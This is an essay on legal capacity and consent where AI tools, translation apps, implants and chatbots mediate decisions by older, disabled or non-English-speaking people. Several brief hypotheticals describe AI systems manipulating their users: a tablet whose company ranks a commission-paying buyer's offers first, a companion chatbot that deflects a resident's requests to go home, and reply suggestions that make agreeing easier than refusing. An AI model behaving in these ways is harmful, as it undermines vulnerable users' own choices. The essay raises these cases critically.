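The Act presumes that every adult has capacity, so anyone who says otherwise has to prove it. Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice by any means. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way, or of not choosing at all. In *CC v KK* (2012), which concerned an elderly woman who wanted to leave a nursing home, the judge said that she needed to understand only the salient points, not every detail. He also said that assessors should give a person detailed options, because she cannot weigh options that nobody has described to her.

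An inability to make a decision counts as a lack of capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes it. ICLR (2025), a law-reporting service, summarises an appeal in which the first judge had combined the questions of inability and cause. Assessors must identify the relevant information, test the four abilities and only then ask about the cause. If they start from the diagnosis, the reasoning becomes circular, and anyone with a mental impairment is likely to fail the test.

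Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed. Those steps include explaining things in simple language or with pictures. Someone who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity, and an unwise choice does not by itself show that she lacks it. The Act's official Code of Practice, which predates today's chatbots, suggests notebooks, photographs, videos and voice recorders as ways to help people retain information. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, the government has not revised the main Code since publishing it in 2007 and abandoned a new draft after consulting on it in 2022.

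### Joan's house

In a hypothetical case, Joan is 78 and has early Alzheimer's disease. A buyer has offered £400,000 for her house, and she could move to a flat near her daughter. Her tablet reminds her of the facts, summarises her options and drafts her reply to the estate agent.

| Ability | The tablet supports Joan if | The tablet replaces an ability she lacks if |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | It puts the agent's letter into plain words, and she can explain that she would have to move out | She can read the summary aloud but cannot say what would change |
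| Retaining | It reminds her of the offer, and she then remembers it for long enough to choose | It keeps a perfect record, but she loses each fact before she can use it |
| Using or weighing | It lists the gains and losses, and she says her garden matters more than the money | It recommends selling, and she agrees to whatever it recommends |
| Communicating | It turns "yes, but not before Christmas" into a polite letter | It writes an acceptance although she has given no answer |

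A bad summary can make Joan look less capable than she is. Suppose it leaves out that any cash she keeps from the sale may count when the council decides whether she must pay for her own care. If she does not mention this, the assessor should explain it and ask again, because she cannot understand information she has not been given.

The tablet can help Joan most with her memory. She does not have to remember on Thursday what she learned on Monday if the tablet shows it to her again and she can retain it long enough to decide. The Act allows this without treating the tablet as part of her mind, which is how Clark and Chalmers treated Otto's notebook. An assessor who tests Joan without the tablet has arguably skipped a practicable step. The Dutch patient was competent only with his brain stimulator off, and Joan's capacity may similarly depend on her using the tablet. If it does, she will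 also need the tablet when she signs the contract.

Selling a house takes months and involves several decisions, including whether to accept the offer and whether to sign. Joan may have forgotten the first decision by the time she reaches the second. If she hears the same facts on three days and each time chooses to sell for her own reasons, her consistency is good evidence of capacity. If her answer keeps changing, the assessor should find out why, because people with excellent memories also change their minds about moving.

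Communication is usually the easiest part of the test, because even a blink that means yes or no is enough. A fluent draft from the tablet raises a separate doubt about whether the words are the person's own.

A court reviewing a completed sale applies older common-law rules and will generally hold Joan to the contract unless the buyer knew she lacked capacity. A careful assessment before she signs therefore protects her much better than a lawsuit afterwards.

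### Whether a machine may do the weighing

People without impairments also get help with weighing decisions. A man may ask his estate agent what to do and sign on that advice, and nobody checks whether he weighed the options himself. Joan may have better reasons for relying on her tablet. She knows that she loses track of figures, the tablet has been reliable for a year, and last spring she told it what she cared about. If she trusts its recommendation for those reasons, she has weighed whether to take advice. Requiring more of her than of the man would disadvantage her because of her illness.

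The reply is that capacity under the Act depends on what a person is able to do. The man could weigh the price against the garden if he chose to, but Joan may not be able to. She may also be unable to notice when the tablet's advice conflicts with what she wants. If so, her trust in it is no longer a judgement about its quality.

In a 2020 case described in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental capacity, the internet, and when is it better to be honest*, a judge accepted a similar argument. The court was considering whether C, a 28-year-old woman with a moderate intellectual disability, could make her own decisions about using social media and the internet. She would have needed continuous one-to-one supervision. The local authority said that support can become so integral to a decision that the person is "little more than an automaton". Judge Rogers found that C could not understand,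 retain and weigh the information independently, and said that with that much prompting her decision would be "a fiction rather than a genuine exercise in autonomy". The commentary adds that such a fiction lets people avoid asking who is providing the support and on what basis. When the support comes from a tablet, it is provided partly by the company that chose what the tablet's summaries emphasise.

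The reply fits the words of the Act better, but it does not rule out a tablet that recommends. The assessor needs to find out whether Joan can disagree with the recommendation. Before it appears, the assessor could ask Joan what she wants, since people who see advice first tend to follow it. The assessor could then change a fact, perhaps by telling Joan that the buyer wants her out within a fortnight. If Joan objects that she would have nowhere to put the piano, she is using the information. If she would accept any recommendation, even to sell for £1, she is leaving the weighing to the tablet and lacks capacity for this decision.

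A person can need support and still have mental capacity. Chambers and Partners' *Re W* reports a case about whether a vulnerable woman had capacity to decide about sex and marriage. Her opponents argued that she might understand the information in theory but could not apply it under pressure. Her lawyers said she could make decisions when she had support and was not under duress, and Judge Farquhar agreed that she had capacity.

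Assessors may be tempted to use AI too. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), written by a group of barristers, calls it "profoundly problematic" to rely on AI to complete capacity assessments, rather than just to transcribe interviews, even if a human checks the result. It cites a social worker whose transcription tool wrongly recorded that a client had suicidal thoughts. The barristers also warn that using AI for documents that go to court carries significant legal risks until judges have ruled on it, especially if its use isn't disclosed. If Joan's assessor relied on AI, she could fail because one program summarised her house sale badly, or because another misreported what she said about it.

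### Article 12 and the case for support

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the Convention explained that legal capacity, the power to hold rights and act on them, must not depend on mental capacity. The committee rejects functional tests like the English one. It thinks that authorities apply them in a discriminatory way, and that anyone using them wrongly presumes to judge the inner workings of another person's mind.

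Under this approach, Joan does not have to pass a test to keep control of her house. The tablet is a form of support, and others should help her carry out her wishes. If they make serious efforts and still cannot discover what she wants, they should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, not on what they think would be good for her.

This would protect people who know what they want but cannot explain it to an assessor's satisfaction. Joan may be hopeless with figures and still be certain that she wants to die in her own bedroom. But if she has no settled wish, or says yes to the agent and no to her daughter, someone has to choose an interpretation. Calling this "100% supported decision-making", in the phrase Mental Capacity Law and Policy uses, may only hide that another person has decided. Under English law, someone else openly makes the decision and must consider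 Joan's wishes, but her best interests can override them. The UK has ratified the Convention without making it part of domestic law, so an English court would still apply the 2005 Act.

In June 2026, English law moved towards accepting the views of people who lack capacity, but only on deprivation of liberty. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held that a person who lacks capacity to decide about her care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive her of her liberty. To give this consent, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (2026), she must be conscious of her surroundings, have a basic understanding of her living circumstances and show that she accepts them. Three charities had urged the court to take particular care because it was deciding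 without the facts of any individual's case.

If Joan later lives contentedly in a care home with locked doors, she may therefore be able to consent to staying there even if she can no longer decide to sell a house. The ruling does not lower the standard for a sale, but it could make it important to know how a device affects her objections. The court said sedatives matter if they can suppress a person's protests. A companion chatbot that changes the subject whenever Joan asks to go home might raise the same concern, because her silence would be poor evidence that she was happy.

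### Undue influence by a helper or a program

A person can have capacity and still give in to someone who abuses her trust. English courts can set aside a contract or gift obtained through undue influence. Sometimes there is direct proof of threats or pressure, but more often the court infers the influence, using the approach the House of Lords set out in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001). Joan would have to show that she placed trust and confidence in her helper and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The helper would then need evidence that Joan acted freely, such as proof that she had independent advice.

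If Joan sells her house to her nephew for half the market price, the sale needs more explanation than a sale to a stranger at full price, particularly if he has become her only visitor. A judge would want to know who chose the solicitor, whether the nephew sat in on the meeting and whether Joan had mentioned the idea to anyone else. The log on her tablet might help answer some of these questions. If it shows that the nephew deleted a higher offer from the summary and added a daily reminder that she had promised him the house, the influence is his, just as it would be if he had left notes on the fridge.

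The company behind the tablet is a harder case. Suppose it advertises the program as a trusted guide for people with dementia but takes a commission from a house-buying firm and puts that firm's offers first. A company can exert undue influence, and Joan could argue that she trusted this one. The court would have to decide whether using a product can create the kind of relationship the doctrine requires. Even if it can, Joan could recover the house only if she showed that the buyer took part or had reason to suspect something was wrong. In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025), the Supreme Court took a fairly strict view of when a lender should suspect something, holding that a bank must take precautions when part of a couple's joint loan will pay off one partner's debts.

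If the program favours selling only because of an accident of its training, the doctrine probably does not help Joan, because it exists to stop one person from exploiting another and nobody has exploited her. Yet she may be just as badly affected, since people in the autocomplete experiments shifted their opinions without noticing that the tool was biased. She would have to argue instead that she lacked capacity or that the company was negligent.

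### What trials of memory aids have found

The most substantial trial tested reminders, not AI advice. Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”*, studied 1,078 people in Spain and Sweden with mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking skills that often comes before dementia. Each had a family carer or other informal helper. The researchers randomly gave about half of these pairs a 90-minute training session and a tablet app with reminders about medicines and appointments, plus games and photographs. The others received only their usual care.

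After 18 months, quality of life was 0.75 points better in the group with the app, on a questionnaire with 13 items scored from 1 to 4. The gain was small, and everyone knew who had the app, which may have affected their answers. The researchers counted leftover pills to check whether people had taken their medicines and found no significant difference between the groups. All the participants could manage their own medicines when they joined, so there may have been little room for improvement. Scores on a general test of cognition did not differ significantly either. About 40% of the pairs dropped out.

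Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, tested a voice assistant in a trial of 30 Australians who had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Fifteen of them met a psychologist online, chose two or three goals, such as keeping appointments or cooking favourite recipes, and received spoken prompts from an Amazon device for 12 weeks. Nine of the 15 met or exceeded their goals. The comparison group set no goals, so the trial cannot show how many would have met theirs without the device. The only significant difference between the groups was that the device group reported using more memory strategies. Those who used the device rated its usability at 56 out of 100.

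Smaller studies of phones found more encouraging results for everyday forgetting. The review *Metamemory* describes a four-week trial by Scullin and colleagues in which 52 people with mild cognitive impairment used a reminder app or a digital recorder app, which helped them remember to do things they had planned. In a study by El Haj and colleagues, 22 people with Alzheimer's disease used either a phone calendar or a paper one, and those with the phone missed fewer events.

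Remembering an appointment is much simpler than choosing between a house and a flat. None of these trials tested whether a device improves a person's ability to weigh a decision, so Joan's assessor can't assume from them that it does. The trials do support giving her reminders and then checking what she can do with the facts. Ghani and colleagues did something similar, asking participants to renew their consent during the trial because the participants' cognitive capacity was declining.

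### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

A memory aid is little use to a patient who can no longer take part in a decision. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) describes a woman in intensive care with brain damage and failing kidneys. Her children have to decide about dialysis, and perhaps a feeding tube, while trying to remember anything she had said that would suggest her wishes. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only about 68% of the time.

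In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggested instead training a language model on text by or about the individual patient, such as her emails and medical records. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate and would reflect her own reasons and values more directly, while relieving relatives of some of the burden of deciding alone.

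In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin suggests the simpler remedy of giving people very strong incentives to write advance directives while they still can. This would produce a real choice instead of a prediction, but it would come too late for patients who have already lost capacity, and a directive may not cover the illness a person eventually gets.

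In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) proposes a different AI tool for predicting patients' preferences. The content of the training text poses a dilemma. If the woman in intensive care once wrote to her sister that she would never want a feeding tube, her children need someone to find the email, not a model that imitates her. If she wrote only about gardening and politics, the model has to guess from text that may be irrelevant. Defenders can answer that people reveal their attitudes to risk, dependence and religion indirectly, and that a model might find a pattern her children had missed. That is possible but hard to verify. Researchers can compare a model's predictions with the answers of people who still have capacity, but those people are imagining an illness and may feel differently once they have it.

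Even an accurate prediction would not be consent, because the woman did not consider dialysis and agree to it. Her children could forget this when a model writes "I want to go home" in her style. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the proposal, told Kusterbeck that relatives and doctors could consult the predictions and "give them some weight". But exhausted relatives may defer to a confidently worded answer, as many people do with automated advice.

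English law could accommodate such a role. Whoever decides for a patient without capacity must consider her past and present wishes, particularly anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. Her emails would count directly as evidence of those wishes, while a prediction based on them would be weaker evidence that the family could challenge. Under the General Comment, the prediction might contribute to the best interpretation of her will. Joan can still settle some of this herself. She can make an advance decision refusing particular treatments, which doctors must follow if it is valid and covers the situation. She can also say whether anyone may train a model on her letters.

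## Consent given through a translation or communication aid

Even if a person has full capacity to make a decision, a program that translates a question for her or writes out her answer may change what was meant. Her "yes" is good evidence of consent only if she received the question the other person meant to ask and "yes" was the answer she meant to give.

### A driver's permission to search

On 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration on a Kansas highway. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. After learning that the car contained $7,700, Wolting asked if he could search it. He took the answer as a yes and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

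Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police without a warrant or other legal ground can search a car if the driver consents, but the government has to prove the consent. Wolting testified that he had typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate turns the first into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* usually means to look for something, and the program translates the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car?"

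Two professional interpreters gave evidence. Sara Gardner said the translation was literally correct but was not the question Wolting meant to ask. She counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. Johana Garcia said that a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in quite those words, so Cruz-Zamora would have had to guess what Wolting wanted.

In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found no valid consent and excluded the drugs from evidence. Consent had to be "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". The patrol car's camera had recorded Cruz-Zamora's voice, but nobody had kept the questions that the officer, Wolting, typed or the Spanish shown on screen. On the recording, Cruz-Zamora sounds confused, then there is typing, and then he gives several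 versions of "yes". The judge could not tell what Cruz-Zamora was agreeing to, or whether he thought he was obeying an order.

Some of the evidence suggested that Cruz-Zamora understood Wolting was asking to search the car. Wolting had gestured at his own eyes and then at the car. He also testified that Cruz-Zamora told him not to steal his money, which would be an odd reply to someone who only wanted to find the car. The judge did not address that remark when explaining the ruling.

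The government also argued that Wolting had acted in good faith. US courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on another person's mistake, because excluding it would not deter police misconduct. The government said the mistake was Google's, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter's work either. The judge replied that an officer might reasonably use the program to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when he had more reliable options. In effect, the court treated the choice of tool as Wolting's own mistake, which was a little harsh because he said he did not know he could call an interpreter.

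### When courts have accepted a machine translation

Other courts have upheld searches after similarly awkward requests. In *United States v. Leiva* (2016), an officer asked a driver, "¿Puedo buscar su coche?", which literally means "Can I look for your car?" and has the same fault as the question in Kansas. The Seventh Circuit thought the meaning was clear because the car was right beside them.

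*United States of America v. Adan Garcia-Garcia* (Gruender, 2020) gives the fullest statement of the test. An investigator at an Omaha bus station used a phone app to ask Adan Garcia if he could search his *bolsa*, or bag. Garcia said yes. Outside, the investigator pointed to a suitcase, confirmed that it was Garcia's and asked "¿permite?" ("may I?"). Garcia raised his hands and, according to the trial court, nodded. The suitcase contained heroin.

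Gruender asked whether a reasonable officer would have believed that Garcia understood the request and agreed to it. The relevant evidence included the context, whether Garcia's answers fit the questions, and whether the translation came from a reliable source, such as an interpreter or an approved consent form. Under this test, a search can be lawful even if the suspect misunderstood the question.

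Judge Kelly, dissenting, thought that was what had happened. A defence expert had testified that *bolsa* normally means a small cloth bag, and Garcia had one on the bus and started walking towards it after giving his consent. After his arrest, when the investigator tried to read him his rights through the app, Garcia said he could not understand it. Kelly also pointed out that the investigator had a Spanish consent form but did not use it. The majority relied on Garcia's failure to object while the investigator opened the suitcase, but people often stay silent in front of a police officer whether or not they agree.

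| Case | The translation | Signs of understanding | Was the consent valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cruz-Zamora* (Kansas, 2018) | "Search" probably became "look for" | He said nine times that he did not understand | No |
| *Garcia-Garcia* (Eighth Circuit, 2020) | "Bag" became a word that usually means a small bag | He answered five questions appropriately | Yes, by two votes to one |
| *Ramirez-Mendoza* (Pennsylvania, 2021) | A request apparently became a statement | She nodded, after several garbled exchanges | No, but the search was lawful for another reason |
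| *Ceja-Torres* (Sixth Circuit, 2025) | No evidence of an error | He answered appropriately and nodded | Yes |

In *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, an officer used a translation app to speak with a driver. The app's translation said that her boyfriend, a truck driver, "is a trailer". The officer then said he would like to search the car, "okay?", but by the government's own translation, the app's version was that he liked to search the car to make sure it was all right. The judge thought a statement like that was more coercive than a question. He accepted that the app often worked, but wrote that it "need only fail once" to defeat consent. The fentanyl still stayed in evidence because the driver's false identification and other suspicious facts gave the officer probable cause to search without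 her permission.

In *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*, Griffin (2025) wanted evidence of an actual translation error. The defence produced screenshots in which Google Translate had confused "search" with "register", but nothing showed that it had done so during the stop. The driver had answered the trooper's questions without any sign of confusion.

These rulings conflict less than they seem to. In *Garcia-Garcia* and *Ceja-Torres*, the appeal courts asked only whether the trial judge had clearly got the facts wrong, so they might also have let the opposite finding stand. Whether the driver was visibly confused explains most of the results better than the quality of the Spanish does.

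An officer who doesn't use the app can have the same problem. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Enrique Miranda Martinez* (2024), the officer asked for permission with a Spanish phrase he had learned in police training. Google Translate renders it as "allow vehicle registration?" The court still upheld the search. In Ohio, a driver repeatedly held out his phone so that someone could interpret, but the officer refused. She asked for his consent in English, and he shrugged and said "No problem". She later called an interpreter to read him his rights. Osowik (2025), in *State v. Arce*, agreed with the trial court that the driver had not given valid consent.

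Police could avoid most of these disputes by saving the original question and its translation, and by asking the driver to say in his own words what he is agreeing to. A doctor who explains an operation through a translation app could do the same.

### Who was typing in the Stubblefield case

Nobody doubted that the drivers had answered for themselves, but a criminal case in New Jersey depended partly on whether a man had written the messages that appeared under his name.

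Marjorie Anna Stubblefield, a professor at Rutgers University, practised facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while they type. In 2009 she began using it with a 29-year-old man known in court as D.J., who had cerebral palsy and could not speak. His mother and brother were his court-appointed guardians. In 2011 Stubblefield told them that she and D.J. had had sex and were in love, and he appeared to type the same. His family tested him with questions that only he was meant to be able to answer, and by their account the typed answers were wrong.

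A jury convicted Stubblefield of aggravated sexual assault in 2015, and the judge sentenced her to 12 years in prison. The prosecution had to prove that D.J. was too mentally impaired to consent and that Stubblefield knew or should have known this. Her sincere belief in the messages was therefore not a complete defence. She knew that some studies had discredited the technique but thought others supported it.

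The trial judge had excluded evidence based on facilitated communication as unreliable. She had also excluded an assessment by a defence expert, Rosemary Crossley, who said D.J. had answered 43 of 45 scored questions correctly without physical support. Crossley had held the answering device. The judge watched the video and suspected that Crossley moved it away after D.J. hit one answer, before he could hit another. In *State of New Jersey v. Marjorie Anna Stubblefield*, Koblitz (2017) ordered a new trial because the jury should have decided how much weight to give Crossley's assessment. Koblitz did not rule that the technique worked or that D.J. could consent.

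Instead of facing a second trial, Stubblefield pleaded guilty in 2018 to a lesser offence, aggravated criminal sexual contact, and admitted that she should have known D.J. was legally unable to consent, according to Fox News' *Professor accused of assaulting disabled man pleads guilty*. The judge sentenced her to time already served. D.J.'s family had also won $4 million from her in a civil case.

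### Experiments on facilitated messages

Researchers can find out who is writing a message typed with a facilitator's help by giving the facilitator and the disabled person different information. In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 people with autism and nine facilitators. They showed each pair pictures and asked the disabled person to type what he saw. In some trials, the facilitator saw a different picture or none. The typed answers were correct only when both had seen the same picture. When they had seen different pictures, the answer sometimes named the facilitator's.

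Howard Shane, who later testified against Stubblefield, ran a similar test in Maine after a girl's typed messages accused her family of abuse. In the test, the typed words matched what the facilitator, Janyce Boynton, had seen. Boynton had believed the girl was writing the messages. She gave up the technique and became one of its best-known critics.

A facilitator who steers another person's hand while helping them type may sincerely believe that she did not. In 2003 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked volunteers to place their fingers on another person's and sense that person's answers to yes-or-no questions. The other person was working for the researchers and had not heard the questions. The volunteers still answered easy questions correctly far more often than chance would predict, and gave their partner much of the credit. People can evidently make small movements without feeling responsible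 for them, so a facilitator's honest testimony that she did not steer the hand is weak evidence.

A 2014 review by Ralf Schlosser and colleagues found no evidence that disabled people wrote the facilitated messages and strong evidence that the facilitators did. These findings do not apply to people who type without anyone touching them, for example with an eye tracker.

A program that completes a disabled person's sentences can go wrong in a similar way. It can use the other speaker's question to generate a plausible answer from very little user input, so a fluent reply does not show that the user composed it. But unlike a facilitator, a program can keep an exact record of what the user contributed. The user may also be able to read the suggestion and reject it, whereas nobody established that D.J. could do that.

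### Speech implants and suggested replies

Speech implants record activity in the parts of the brain that control the mouth and tongue. Software estimates which sounds the user is trying to make, and a language model then selects the most likely words. In 2025 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis, who had used such an implant at home for nearly two years. When the researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of them right.

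Everyday conversation was harder. He rated about 92% of some 183,000 sentences as at least mostly correct. Even a mostly correct sentence can lack the word "not", which could turn a refusal of treatment into consent.

Another 2025 study, by Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues, turned a man's brain signals into a synthetic voice without using a language model to tidy up the words. Listeners understood a little under 60% of them. The figures for the two systems are not directly comparable because the systems do different jobs, but they suggest how much of a sentence's clarity may come from a language model.

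Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded imagined speech with up to 74% accuracy. A device that does this could broadcast a thought its user never meant to share. The researchers tried a password, starting the decoding only when the user imagined a particular phrase, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time. The password protects the user's privacy, but it does not show that the decoded words are right.

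Some devices suggest whole replies. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and controls a computer through an implant made by Neuralink, has used the chatbot Grok to draft answers for him to choose from. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith picked Grok's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. He didn't think of the joke, but reading it and choosing to send it is enough to make him responsible for it, much as a person who signs a document adopts text that someone else drafted.

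Agreeing to surgery requires more care. Suppose Tom, who can no longer speak, is deciding whether to have a feeding tube. A nurse asks if he is ready to go ahead. His device picks up her question and offers "Yes, please", "Thank you for explaining" and "Can we do it this week?" Selecting the first suggestion takes a second, while spelling out a refusal with his eyes takes two minutes. The program makes agreeing much easier than refusing, even though Tom still chooses his reply.

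The device should always offer "no" and "none of these" beside any suggested "yes". It should show Tom the full sentence, and speak or send it only after he confirms it with a separate signal, such as a long blink. If he doesn't respond in time, the device should cancel the message, because he may just be tired. He also needs a quick way to withdraw a sentence after the device has spoken it.

### Evidence that a message is the user's own

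If Tom's brother later claims that the device consented for Tom, a court would want the log, which should show what Tom entered, what the program added and which suggestions he rejected. A log of only the finished sentences would be nearly as unhelpful as the recording in Kansas.

The log would be more convincing if Tom had also passed a test like Wheeler's. Someone could show him an object while the nurse is out of the room and the device's microphone is off, then ask him to name it. If he succeeds repeatedly, he can evidently communicate what he knows through the device. The tester could also plant a wrong suggestion to see whether he rejects it.

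Neither test proves that Tom wrote one particular "yes". To check that, the nurse should switch off the suggestions and ask whether he would rather manage without the tube. If he agreed to it, he should answer "no". She could then ask for his reasons and return the next day. It would also help if he answered through a second channel, such as looking up for yes and down for no, provided that nobody is holding his head or hand.

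These checks should be stricter for surgery than for ordinary conversation. If Tom had to pass a test before anyone believed he wanted tea, the device would give him less of a voice than other people have. He may also fail a test because he is exhausted or a sensor is badly adjusted, so doctors should not treat failure as proof that he has nothing to say.

### A chatbot that explains the operation

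An AI system can also be on the doctor's side of the conversation. In *Consent-GPT*, Jemima Allen and colleagues (2024) proposed letting a chatbot obtain consent before some operations. Surgeons already delegate much of this work to junior doctors, who may have little time and may never have performed the procedure. A chatbot could answer questions in plain language, at home, for as long as the patient liked. Allen and colleagues thought this might be far more beneficial than current practice in some situations, but they also discussed inaccurate answers, privacy and patients who click through without reading.

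Chatbots can write clearer explanations than many surgeons do. Hannah Decker and colleagues (2023) compared consent documents written by a chatbot and by surgeons for six common operations. The chatbot's were easier to read and described benefits and alternatives better, but they described risks no better. The model is now several generations old, and the study didn't measure what patients understood.

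Understanding is harder to improve. In a 2009 randomised experiment, Timothy Bickmore and colleagues had an animated computer character explain a consent form for medical research. People with adequate health literacy understood more from the character than from a human or from reading alone, while those with limited health literacy understood little with any method. Participants were nevertheless most satisfied with the character, and most willing to sign after its explanation. A hospital that measured only satisfaction could conclude that its chatbot was working even though many patients had not understood the consent form.

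In 2024 Sarah Savage and colleagues reported on a scripted chatbot that sought consent for genetic research. It took less time than a conversation with staff, and most users passed a quiz on what they had agreed to. The patients were deciding about research rather than an operation, and a language model can invent or omit risks in a way a scripted program cannot. But a quiz is a sensible safeguard for either kind of program, as long as a person talks to those who fail.

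### Who answers for an omitted risk

Suppose a singer needs a thyroid operation. The hospital's chatbot explains it and answers her questions but never mentions the small risk of lasting damage to her voice. She agrees, the surgeon operates with proper care, and her voice is damaged.

In English law, her consent would usually still prevent the operation from being an assault, because she knew broadly what the surgeon was going to do, so her claim would be in negligence. Under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in her position would think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that she would. A singer would think a risk to her voice significant. She would also have to show that the omission made a difference, usually because she would have refused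 or postponed the operation.

The surgeon could not defend himself just by saying the chatbot had handled consent. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, lets doctors delegate the task to someone suitably trained and competent, but the doctors must still make sure the patient has had the information she needs. A surgeon who never checked what the chatbot covers would have a weak defence. If the chatbot normally mentions the voice and failed to do so once without warning, he would have a better argument that he took reasonable care, and the hospital or the developer might be held responsible instead.

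Pennsylvania has been stricter. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), its Supreme Court held that a surgeon had to provide the information personally and could not rely on what his physician assistant had told the patient. The state legislature changed the rule in 2021 to let surgeons delegate this task to other qualified practitioners. A chatbot is not a qualified practitioner, so a surgeon there could use one to prepare a patient for the conversation but not to replace that conversation.

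The transcript could weaken either side's case. If the singer told the chatbot about her career and nobody passed this on, the hospital would struggle to argue that it could not have known what mattered to her. If the chatbot warned her about the risk to her voice, and she asked two questions about it before agreeing, her claim would probably fail. A record that she ticked a box four seconds after a long list of risks appeared would prove much less. In *Montgomery*, the judges said a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.
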